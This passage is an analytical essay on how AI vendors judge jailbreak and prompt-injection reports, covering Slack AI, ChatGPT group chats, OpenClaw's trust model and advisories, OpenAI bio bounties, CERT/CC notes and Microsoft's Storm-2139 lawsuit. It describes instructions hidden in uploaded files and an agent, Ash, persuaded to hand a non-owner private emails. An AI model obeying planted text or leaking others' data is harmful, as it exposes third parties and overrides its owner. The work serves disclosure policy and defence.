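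Slack accurately described the attacker in PromptArmor's test as someone with an existing account, and needing an account reduces the number of possible attackers. The attack can still do harm, because people create private channels to keep information from some of their colleagues. Attackers may also have stopped needing an account on the day of the report, when Slack AI began to search uploaded files. PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider could hide instructions in a PDF and wait for an employee to upload it, but had not tested this.

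### Group chats in ChatGPT

In Slack, the attacker and the victim used the same index but asked their questions separately, whereas ChatGPT's group chats put everyone in one conversation. OpenAI began testing the feature in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on November 13, 2025, and a week later began extending it to all logged-in users on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) explains that everyone in a group could see the messages and the list of participants. ChatGPT could search the web, read uploaded files and create images for the group. Each group had its own custom instructions for how ChatGPT should respond.

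In these group chats, OpenAI did not let ChatGPT use its memories of members or save new ones. According to a forum reply to Amoomoji in *Human–Multi-AI Collaborative Group Chats*, which cites OpenAI's help center, ChatGPT also did not use members' account-level instructions or individual conversation history.

This design removed the most obvious target for an attack between members. If one member of a group had told ChatGPT to reveal everything it knew about another, it could have repeated what the group had already read, but it had no access to the other member's memories or private chats. The same request to a shared agent connected to everyone's mail could have exposed private emails.

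A member could still have influenced the answers that others in the group chat received. Someone who wanted the group to book a friend's hotel might have uploaded a travel guide with hidden instructions to recommend it. The others would be victims if they paid for a worse holiday as a result, but the attacker would have crossed no boundary OpenAI had described, because every member was allowed to upload files and ask for advice. OpenAI has not published a decision on such a case. Microsoft would probably treat it as a content-related issue.

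Members could also have misjudged what they were sharing. If someone added a friend to an existing conversation, ChatGPT copied the conversation into a new group chat. This kept later messages out of the original, but the friend could presumably read everything in the copy. Anyone in the group could then pass on the invitation link. Someone who had discussed a medical problem earlier in the conversation might have wanted only one friend to see it, but another member could have invited a stranger. People had to accept an invitation before joining, but OpenAI does not mention any need for other members' approval.

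When ChatGPT answered someone in a group, the choice of model depended on that person's plan, and the answer counted toward that person's usage limit. This resembles the use of the speaker's permissions in the payroll example, except that everyone in the group could read the answer.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join group chats from July 9, 2026, and existing groups would later become read-only. Members could still see the messages, files and images already shared. OpenAI said it wanted to simplify the product and did not mention security as a reason.

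### OpenClaw's trust boundary

OpenClaw takes the opposite approach to shared data. People install it on their own computer or server, where a program called the gateway connects a model to chat services, files and tools that can run commands. OpenClaw's developers document with unusual clarity what they do and do not promise to people who share a gateway.

Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, each gateway has one trust boundary. A single operator or a "mutually trusting team" may use it. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares the authority to use its tools.

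The earlier security page described OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one user. A heading called a shared Slack workspace a "real risk", but the page also accepted an agent shared by one company team and used strictly for business. In newer wording, the developers say they support group chats and use by several people inside the trust boundary. They now endorse more kinds of sharing, but they still do not promise to protect the people inside that boundary from each other.

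As a result, private conversations with a shared agent may not stay private. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every agent on the gateway, "including other users' transcripts", though an operator can restrict this. Operators can also give teammates different roles, but OpenClaw describes these as guardrails for collaboration, not as isolation.

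Reports that ignore this model usually fail. OpenClaw closes two kinds of claims that it says people often report: those that assume hostile users on one shared gateway, and those that rely on prompt injection without bypassing a policy, a login or a sandbox. According to a copy of its reporting rules, OpenClaw asks researchers to state that their report "does not rely on adversarial operators sharing one gateway host/config". It may close a report as invalid if this statement is missing.

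Several of the successful attacks by Shapira and colleagues would probably fall outside OpenClaw's definition of a vulnerability. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash complained of missing emails, claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list. Ash supplied 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. A stranger received private emails from the owner's correspondents, so both conditions of the test seem to hold. But the researcher was allowed to message Ash and obtained the emails by persuading it. OpenClaw's documentation describes most failures in similar terms: "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

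OpenClaw accepts reports when someone gets past a restriction that its software is supposed to enforce. Three advisories from 2026 concern agents shared by several people. CVELogic's *Slack interactive callbacks could skip configured sender checks in some shared-workspace flows* reproduces one about Slack's buttons and forms. A workspace member who was not on the operator's list of permitted senders could use them to insert text into an active session. OSV's 2026 entry with the same title scores the flaw 7.6 (High) under the newest version of CVSS.

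Another advisory, GCVE's *Slack thread context could include messages from non-allowlisted senders* (2026), says that when a permitted user replied in a Slack thread, the agent could also receive earlier messages from people who were not permitted to instruct it. A third, OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), says that the tools for reading sessions and sending messages to them allowed broader access than some operators of shared agents intended.

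| | Buttons and forms | Thread history | Session tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the hostile text | A workspace member who may not instruct the agent | Someone who may not instruct the agent | Potentially any user of the shared agent |
| Whose session | An active session the member had no right to write in | The permitted user's | The requesting user's |
| Who could suffer harm | The people who rely on that session | The permitted user | Users whose sessions the tools could reach |
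| Which boundary | The list of permitted senders | The list of permitted senders | A limit that some operators had expected |
| OpenClaw's decision | Advisory and fix, rated High | Advisory and fix | Advisory, rated Medium |

The first decision fits the trust model well, because the attacker starts outside the list and gets text in anyway. The decision on thread history fits less clearly, because OpenClaw's earlier security page treated a report showing only that the model could see text from people outside the list as a hardening suggestion, not a bypass. OpenClaw still published an advisory, perhaps because some operators had relied on the list to keep such text away from the model.

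The session tools fit least well. In February 2026, OpenClaw published an advisory with a severity rating, though the title used the word "hardening". Its current trust model, however, lists broad access to sessions among the findings OpenClaw closes without action. A researcher who read the advisory could reasonably expect a similar report to succeed, even though the current documentation suggests it would fail.

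OpenClaw also protects the distinction between an agent's owner and its other users if the software checks it. OSV's *OpenClaw's owner-only gateway tool access checks were incomplete* (2026) describes how other users could use private messages to reach actions reserved for the owner. GitLab's *Owner-enforced commands could accept wildcard channel senders as command owners* (2026) describes how the software could treat any sender as the owner if the operator allowed messages from everyone and had not named an owner for commands. That sender could then use commands such as the one that changes settings.

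The researcher who took the name of Ash's owner gained comparable power by convincing the model. OpenClaw treats prompt instructions as a way to reduce misuse and doesn't count them as a boundary. Someone who tricks the model into treating them as the owner may therefore do as much damage as someone who exploits a faulty check, yet have a much weaker vulnerability report.

### When members can attack each other

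OpenClaw defends its model by arguing that everyone who shares an agent is in one trust zone, so they can't attack each other in a way that should concern a security team. This is right for some groups. If five colleagues can already log in to the agent's computer and read every file on it, none of them gains anything by tricking the agent into opening one. Raymond Chen's before-and-after comparison leads to the same conclusion.

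Drawing the boundary around the whole gateway also makes practical sense. OpenClaw's agents can run commands, and developers would struggle to keep five people's data apart inside a program that all five can instruct. If OpenClaw promised to do so, companies might share agents that they should keep separate. It is more honest to tell operators that they need another gateway.

However, people can trust each other without having the same permissions. Ana may trust Dmitri with a company credit card and still have no right to show him Emma's salary. The five are a mutually trusting team in the ordinary sense, so an operator could conclude from OpenClaw's documentation that they may share an agent. If that agent can open the payroll file, Dmitri gains something by manipulating it, and Chen's comparison supports his colleagues. To follow the documentation safely, an operator should ask whether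 every member may see everything the agent can reach.

The argument also depends on what the members know. OpenClaw wrote its trust model for the person who installs the software. Someone who messages the agent from Slack may see only a name and a text box. If Emma asks the agent in a private message how to request sick leave, she has no obvious way to learn that a colleague could later have an agent search her session. OpenClaw's security audit reports some of these settings, but the operator runs the audit. It also lists the ordinary defaults for several agents as information, not as a warning.

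Slack could not have relied on the trust-zone argument for long, even though PromptArmor's attacker and victim belonged to the same workspace, because it offers private channels, which lead users to expect that some members can't read what others write. Members of ChatGPT's group chats had a better basis for judging the risk. They had to accept an invitation, they could see who else was there, and OpenAI told them that their personal memories stayed out of the chat. A member who then posted a secret in the group would have little reason to complain if ChatGPT repeated it to the same people.

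Some victims are not members of the group. The employees on the payroll did not agree to share an agent with Dmitri, and neither did the people whose emails Ash disclosed. Even if all five colleagues sign a statement that they trust each other, they can't consent for everyone whose information the agent can read.

A vendor could make the argument fairer by having a shared agent tell people, before their first message, who else can instruct it and whether others can read their conversation. OpenClaw's gateway already controls which messages reach the agent, so it could probably send this notice in Slack or Discord. If Emma still described her illness there, the vendor could reasonably treat a later disclosure as the team's problem. Without a notice, only the operator has accepted the risk, and the person harmed may be someone else.

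## Jailbreaks that harm people outside the product

Some jailbreaks harm people who have no connection to the product. In a private chat, a user might get a model to explain how to make a weapon, write software that attacks a hospital, or produce sexual images of a real person. Each of these is a self-jailbreak, however many people it harms, because the user does not touch anyone else's account, data or session.

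The most serious objection to the test is that some jailbreaks harm people outside the product. Vendors use the test to set aside reports that matter only to the reporter, but it also sets aside reports of some of the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### Three meanings of "victim"

Whether such a jailbreak meets the victim condition depends on who counts as a victim. The narrowest reading includes only other users of the product. Microsoft's bounty terms come close to this, since they call for a security impact on other users. A wider reading includes anyone the jailbreak harms. On a third reading, the vendor can be the victim, because the output damages its reputation or reveals its secrets.

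| What the user obtains | Victim means another user | Victim means any person | Victim means the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden letter that stays on the screen | Fails | Fails | Holds only if embarrassment counts |
| Sexual images of a real person | Fails | Holds | Holds if damage to reputation counts |
| Malware that the user later turns on a hospital | Fails | Holds once the attack happens | Holds if damage to reputation counts |
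| Weapon instructions that nobody has followed | Fails | Holds only if a risk counts as harm | Holds if damage to reputation counts |
| Private information about the model's reasoning | Fails | Fails | Holds |

The second reading is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a victim, but it requires reviewers to predict what a user will do. Weapon instructions, for example, harm nobody until someone follows them. Google argued that the impact of jailbreaks is hard to assess because they look the same whether or not the user acts on them. That argument is much weaker for sexual images of a real person, because the reviewer can see from the output who the victim is.

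The third reading is too broad, because almost any jailbreak can embarrass a vendor. Vendors apply it selectively. OpenAI pays for leaked information about its models' reasoning, and Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical, but neither counts ordinary embarrassment as harm.

Most of these jailbreaks don't meet the boundary condition, because the user doesn't gain another person's data or permissions. They could meet it only if the model's safeguards counted as a boundary.

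Most vendors whose policies address particular AI flaws do not accept reports of jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36 percent had no channel for reports and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Where policies did address particular AI flaws, 90 percent accepted reports about model extraction, 71 percent about prompt injection, 45 percent about harmful output and only 27 percent about jailbreaks. Vendors were therefore more willing to hear about harmful output than about a method of producing it.

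Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, while the vendors mainly addressed technical vulnerabilities. This suggests that the vendors have left out much of what the public complains about. It doesn't prove that harmful content does more damage than stolen data, since journalists and users submit the incidents and can more easily notice a shocking output than a data leak.

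### OpenAI's biological-risk bounties

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety program, but since July 2025 it has paid selected researchers for some of them through private programs. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) describes the first of these, which covered only ChatGPT agent. OpenAI set ten questions about biological and chemical safety that the model was supposed to refuse. It offered $25,000 to the first researcher who found a single prompt that made the model answer all ten, starting from a clean chat. Such a prompt is called a universal jailbreak because it works on many forbidden requests.

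OpenAI offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts, and could pay smaller amounts for partial success. It invited some researchers it already trusted, and others had to apply with a brief account of their experience and a 150-word plan. Testing began on July 29, 2025. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

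OpenAI has changed the terms several times since. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the ten-question challenge for a newer model in September. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, required researchers to get answers to five questions in the Codex desktop app without triggering moderation.

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned this into an ongoing private program and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The higher reward applied to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27. OpenAI now accepts applications at any time, still requires an NDA and may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

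A researcher wins this reward by typing hostile text into their own session, which harms nobody. Yet the reward is more than six times the $7,500 maximum that SecurityWeek reported for OpenAI's public safety program, which covers attacks on real victims' agents. The reward may be larger partly because universal jailbreaks are hard to find. Still, OpenAI clearly thinks a jailbreak can matter even when it happens in the user's own session.

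The design also avoids several of the problems that led Google to exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI chooses the questions, so its staff know in advance which answers would be dangerous and don't have to guess what a user might do with them. In the 2025 program, OpenAI paid only the first successful researcher, which limited the cost of duplicates. Requiring one prompt to work on every question also rules out most small variations.

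But a program like this covers only the harms that the vendor asks about. A researcher who gets a model to produce sexual images of a real person can't earn anything from a biology challenge. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) adds that researchers whom OpenAI rejects, or who won't sign the NDA, have no safe way to report even a biological jailbreak. The NDA may also prevent researchers who do sign it from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

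### CERT/CC's two notes

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted vulnerability reports since 1988 and helps vendors coordinate fixes. It has no AI product. In 2025 it published vulnerability notes on jailbreaks that many vendors would have excluded.

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 30, 2025) covers a jailbreak called "Time Bandit". According to SC Media, citing BleepingComputer, Dave Kuszmar, who found the jailbreak, went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024.

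CERT/CC based its assessment on what an attacker could do with the output. An attacker could get instructions for making weapons or drugs, or mass-produce phishing emails and malware. CERT/CC also warned that attackers could hide their activity behind a legitimate service. Recipients of the phishing emails would be victims whether or not they used ChatGPT, so the assessment follows the "any person" reading. It also counted the risk of harm, even if no one had been harmed yet.

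In CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed the offending prompt, flagged it as a violation of usage policies, and then answered it anyway. At least part of the problem may therefore have been in the software around the model. If so, engineers might have been able to block the answer once the software had flagged the prompt, which makes OpenAI's general argument that model safety issues are not discrete bugs less convincing in this case.

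In a statement to CERT/CC, OpenAI thanked the reporter and said it did not want people to use its models for malicious purposes. It said it was constantly making them more robust against "exploits, including jailbreaks". According to the note, OpenAI mitigated the problem. It did not say whether it agreed that the jailbreak was a vulnerability.

On April 25, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described Kuszmar's "Inception" jailbreak and another from Jacob Liddle. Inception worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's worked on all of them except Meta AI.

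CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought their presence in so many products increased the risk. A vendor that reviews only its own product would probably miss this. Eight security teams could each rate the same report low and take no action, leaving an attacker able to use the technique on any of their products.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rejected the classification. It told CERT/CC that the system prompt and internal parameters in the example were hallucinations, so no real information had leaked. It considered the report a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", but promised to keep improving the model's protection. Microsoft similarly treats a bypass without a leak as a content-related issue.

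The other vendors' positions are less clear. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the same note recorded no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X as of April 29, and had no entry for Microsoft. It doesn't make clear which companies made changes.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a scheme that bypassed AI safeguards and harmed others. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who modified and supplied them, and users who made images with them. Many of the images were sexual and showed celebrities who had not consented.

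Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on February 27, identified four of the defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that the group stole API keys, which are codes that identify paying customers to a service. The group's software allegedly used these keys to send requests to the Azure OpenAI Service, where Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft also alleges that the group generated thousands of harmful images and depleted the customers' accounts by using their keys.

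Microsoft's main complaint was that the defendants had used stolen credentials and purpose-built software "to break into the computers" that ran the service. Its claims included unauthorized access, fraud and interference with its customers' contracts. It also argued that images carrying its trademark in their metadata harmed its reputation. The victims in these claims are mainly Microsoft and its customers, not the people in the images, probably because Microsoft can't easily sue on a celebrity's behalf. Microsoft did say it was aware of the lasting effects on victims, and it kept the celebrities' names and the images out of its filings.

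Microsoft said that three of the defendants did not appear to have made any content that broke its terms of use. It still named them in four of its seven claims, including those for unauthorized access and trespass, but left them out of the trademark claim and the claim about organized criminal activity. The stolen keys were enough to meet the boundary condition, whatever the defendants did with them.

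In a claim under US copyright law, Microsoft also alleged that the defendants had circumvented its content filters and so gained "unlawful access to portions of Microsoft's Azure software". If a content filter is a barrier to access, bypassing it might meet the boundary condition even without a stolen key. That reading is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's severity table, in which a prompt that only influences a model's output is a content-related issue.

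The two positions don't directly contradict each other, because a company may make a legal argument that its security team would not use to classify reports. The defendants had also combined the bypass with stolen keys, so the complaint doesn't show how Microsoft would treat a customer who used the same bypass with their own key. That customer would still break Microsoft's terms, which forbid working around technical limitations. But most of the claims in the lawsuit would no longer apply, even though the person in the images would suffer just as much.

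| | OpenAI's biological bounty | "Time Bandit" and "Inception" | Storm-2139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the hostile text | An approved researcher | Independent researchers | The users of the service |
| Whose session | The researcher's own | The researchers' own | Sessions under stolen customer keys |
| Who suffered harm | Nobody in the test | Nobody in the tests | The people in the images, Microsoft's customers and Microsoft |
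| Which boundary | None in the security program's sense | None in the usual sense | Customer authentication and, according to Microsoft, its content filters |
| The vendor's decision | A reward outside the public programs | OpenAI mitigated the first, while DeepSeek called Inception a jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability | A lawsuit, and new credentials for the customers |

### Measuring severity without a victim

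In June 2026, a jailbreak without a known victim led the US government to restrict an AI model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then shut off public access to it.

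The researchers had presumably worked in their own sessions, and CNAS does not report that they harmed anyone or reached another user's data. Under the victim and boundary conditions, they had no vulnerability to report. Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the government stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. The two sides had no agreed scale for judging how serious it was.

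Anthropic has since made the model available again and published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

| Axis | What reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? |
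| Breadth | How many different targets or types of attack does it work on? |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? |

None of these questions is about who the victim is or whose session the jailbreak ran in. The total gives a minimum severity, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, reviewers stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

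Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have rated much higher than one that leads a model to find it today, when every scanner can detect it. This is Raymond Chen's before-and-after comparison, applied to what attackers can do outside the product rather than inside it.

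A technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the full score once it is public. A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately may therefore get a lower rating than one who posts it online. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a vendor that based its rewards on the total score would pay researchers less for acting responsibly.

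CNAS proposes a similar scale for the government. The scale would also take into account whether a jailbreak works for only one reply or throughout an agent's long task.

A scale like this also needs a way to judge the quality of the output. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that checks whether the steps in a response are correct, relevant and in a workable order. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a procedure with significant gaps gets about 0.5. A confident but nonsensical response would score low even though the model failed to refuse.

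*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) concludes that companies should not assume a jailbreak makes a model less capable without testing the particular model, jailbreak and task. It reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. The tests used harmless questions and only one company's models, and most of the jailbreaks could not get past current production classifiers. The results are a reason not to count on worse answers to limit the danger from jailbreaks, but they don't show how often attackers succeed.

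CVSS is a poor substitute for a scale like Anthropic's because it mainly measures damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) used CVSS and three other systems to score 56 attacks on language models, and the scores varied little from attack to attack. However, language models did most of the scoring, with human checks, so some of the similarity might have come from the method.

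Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, recommends using CVSS for security findings and a separate, outcome-based scale for safety findings. She works for Intigriti, a bounty platform that sells such scales to its customers. Her examples closely follow the boundary condition. If a prompt makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, CVSS applies. If a model produces hateful language, the harm depends on the audience, and a children's book publisher would be harmed more than a company where the text appeared only on an internal page.

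### One process for every flaw, or narrow security triage

Longpre and colleagues (2025) suggested instead that researchers report every kind of AI flaw through one process. They proposed a standard report form and a Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre told Myers, who covered the proposal for Stanford, that companies would also have to change their policies and researchers would have to start using the tools.

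Longpre and others have since built a working version called FLARE-AI, which lets anyone describe a flaw once and send the report to everyone who needs it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) introduced it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. According to *FLARE-AI*, the project's summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, the designers studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They designed it for flaws such as leaks of private data, harmful content and models that malicious users have tricked.

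FLARE-AI lets a researcher report a flaw and leave the recipients to decide who should handle it, whereas under the vendors' test the researcher has to classify the flaw before knowing where to send it. Someone who found another jailbreak like Inception would no longer have to contact eight companies separately. Carnegie Mellon University says FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC's reporting platform, where experts can review a report, contact the affected vendors and issue CVE identifiers. But when FLARE-AI was released in July 2026, it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

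Vendors have good reason to keep security triage narrow even if all reports arrive through the same system. A security engineer can check whether one customer has read another's mail, but may not know whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work. Reviewing the recipe takes a chemist, and the vendor may not want many of its employees to read it.

Jailbreaks are also harder to fix completely than missing permission checks, but vendors have other ways to deal with harmful users, such as suspending their accounts or taking them to court, as Microsoft did.

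Security researchers commonly publish a flaw after the vendor has had time to fix it, but a biological jailbreak may still work on other companies' models after one company has blocked it, so publishing the prompt could be dangerous for much longer. This justifies some secrecy, but not necessarily the NDAs that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix and share jailbreaks with governments and other affected companies.

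All these arguments support sending jailbreaks to a different team, but they don't justify leaving researchers with no one to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no NDA and lets them warn other vendors.

They also tried the feedback tools that Google recommends. A user could mark a response as unsafe, but could not explain the method that produced it and received no acknowledgment. Such feedback may help Google find patterns across many conversations, but it is a poor way to report one dangerous technique that works on many requests.

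SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, excludes model issues from its bounty program and refers them to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.
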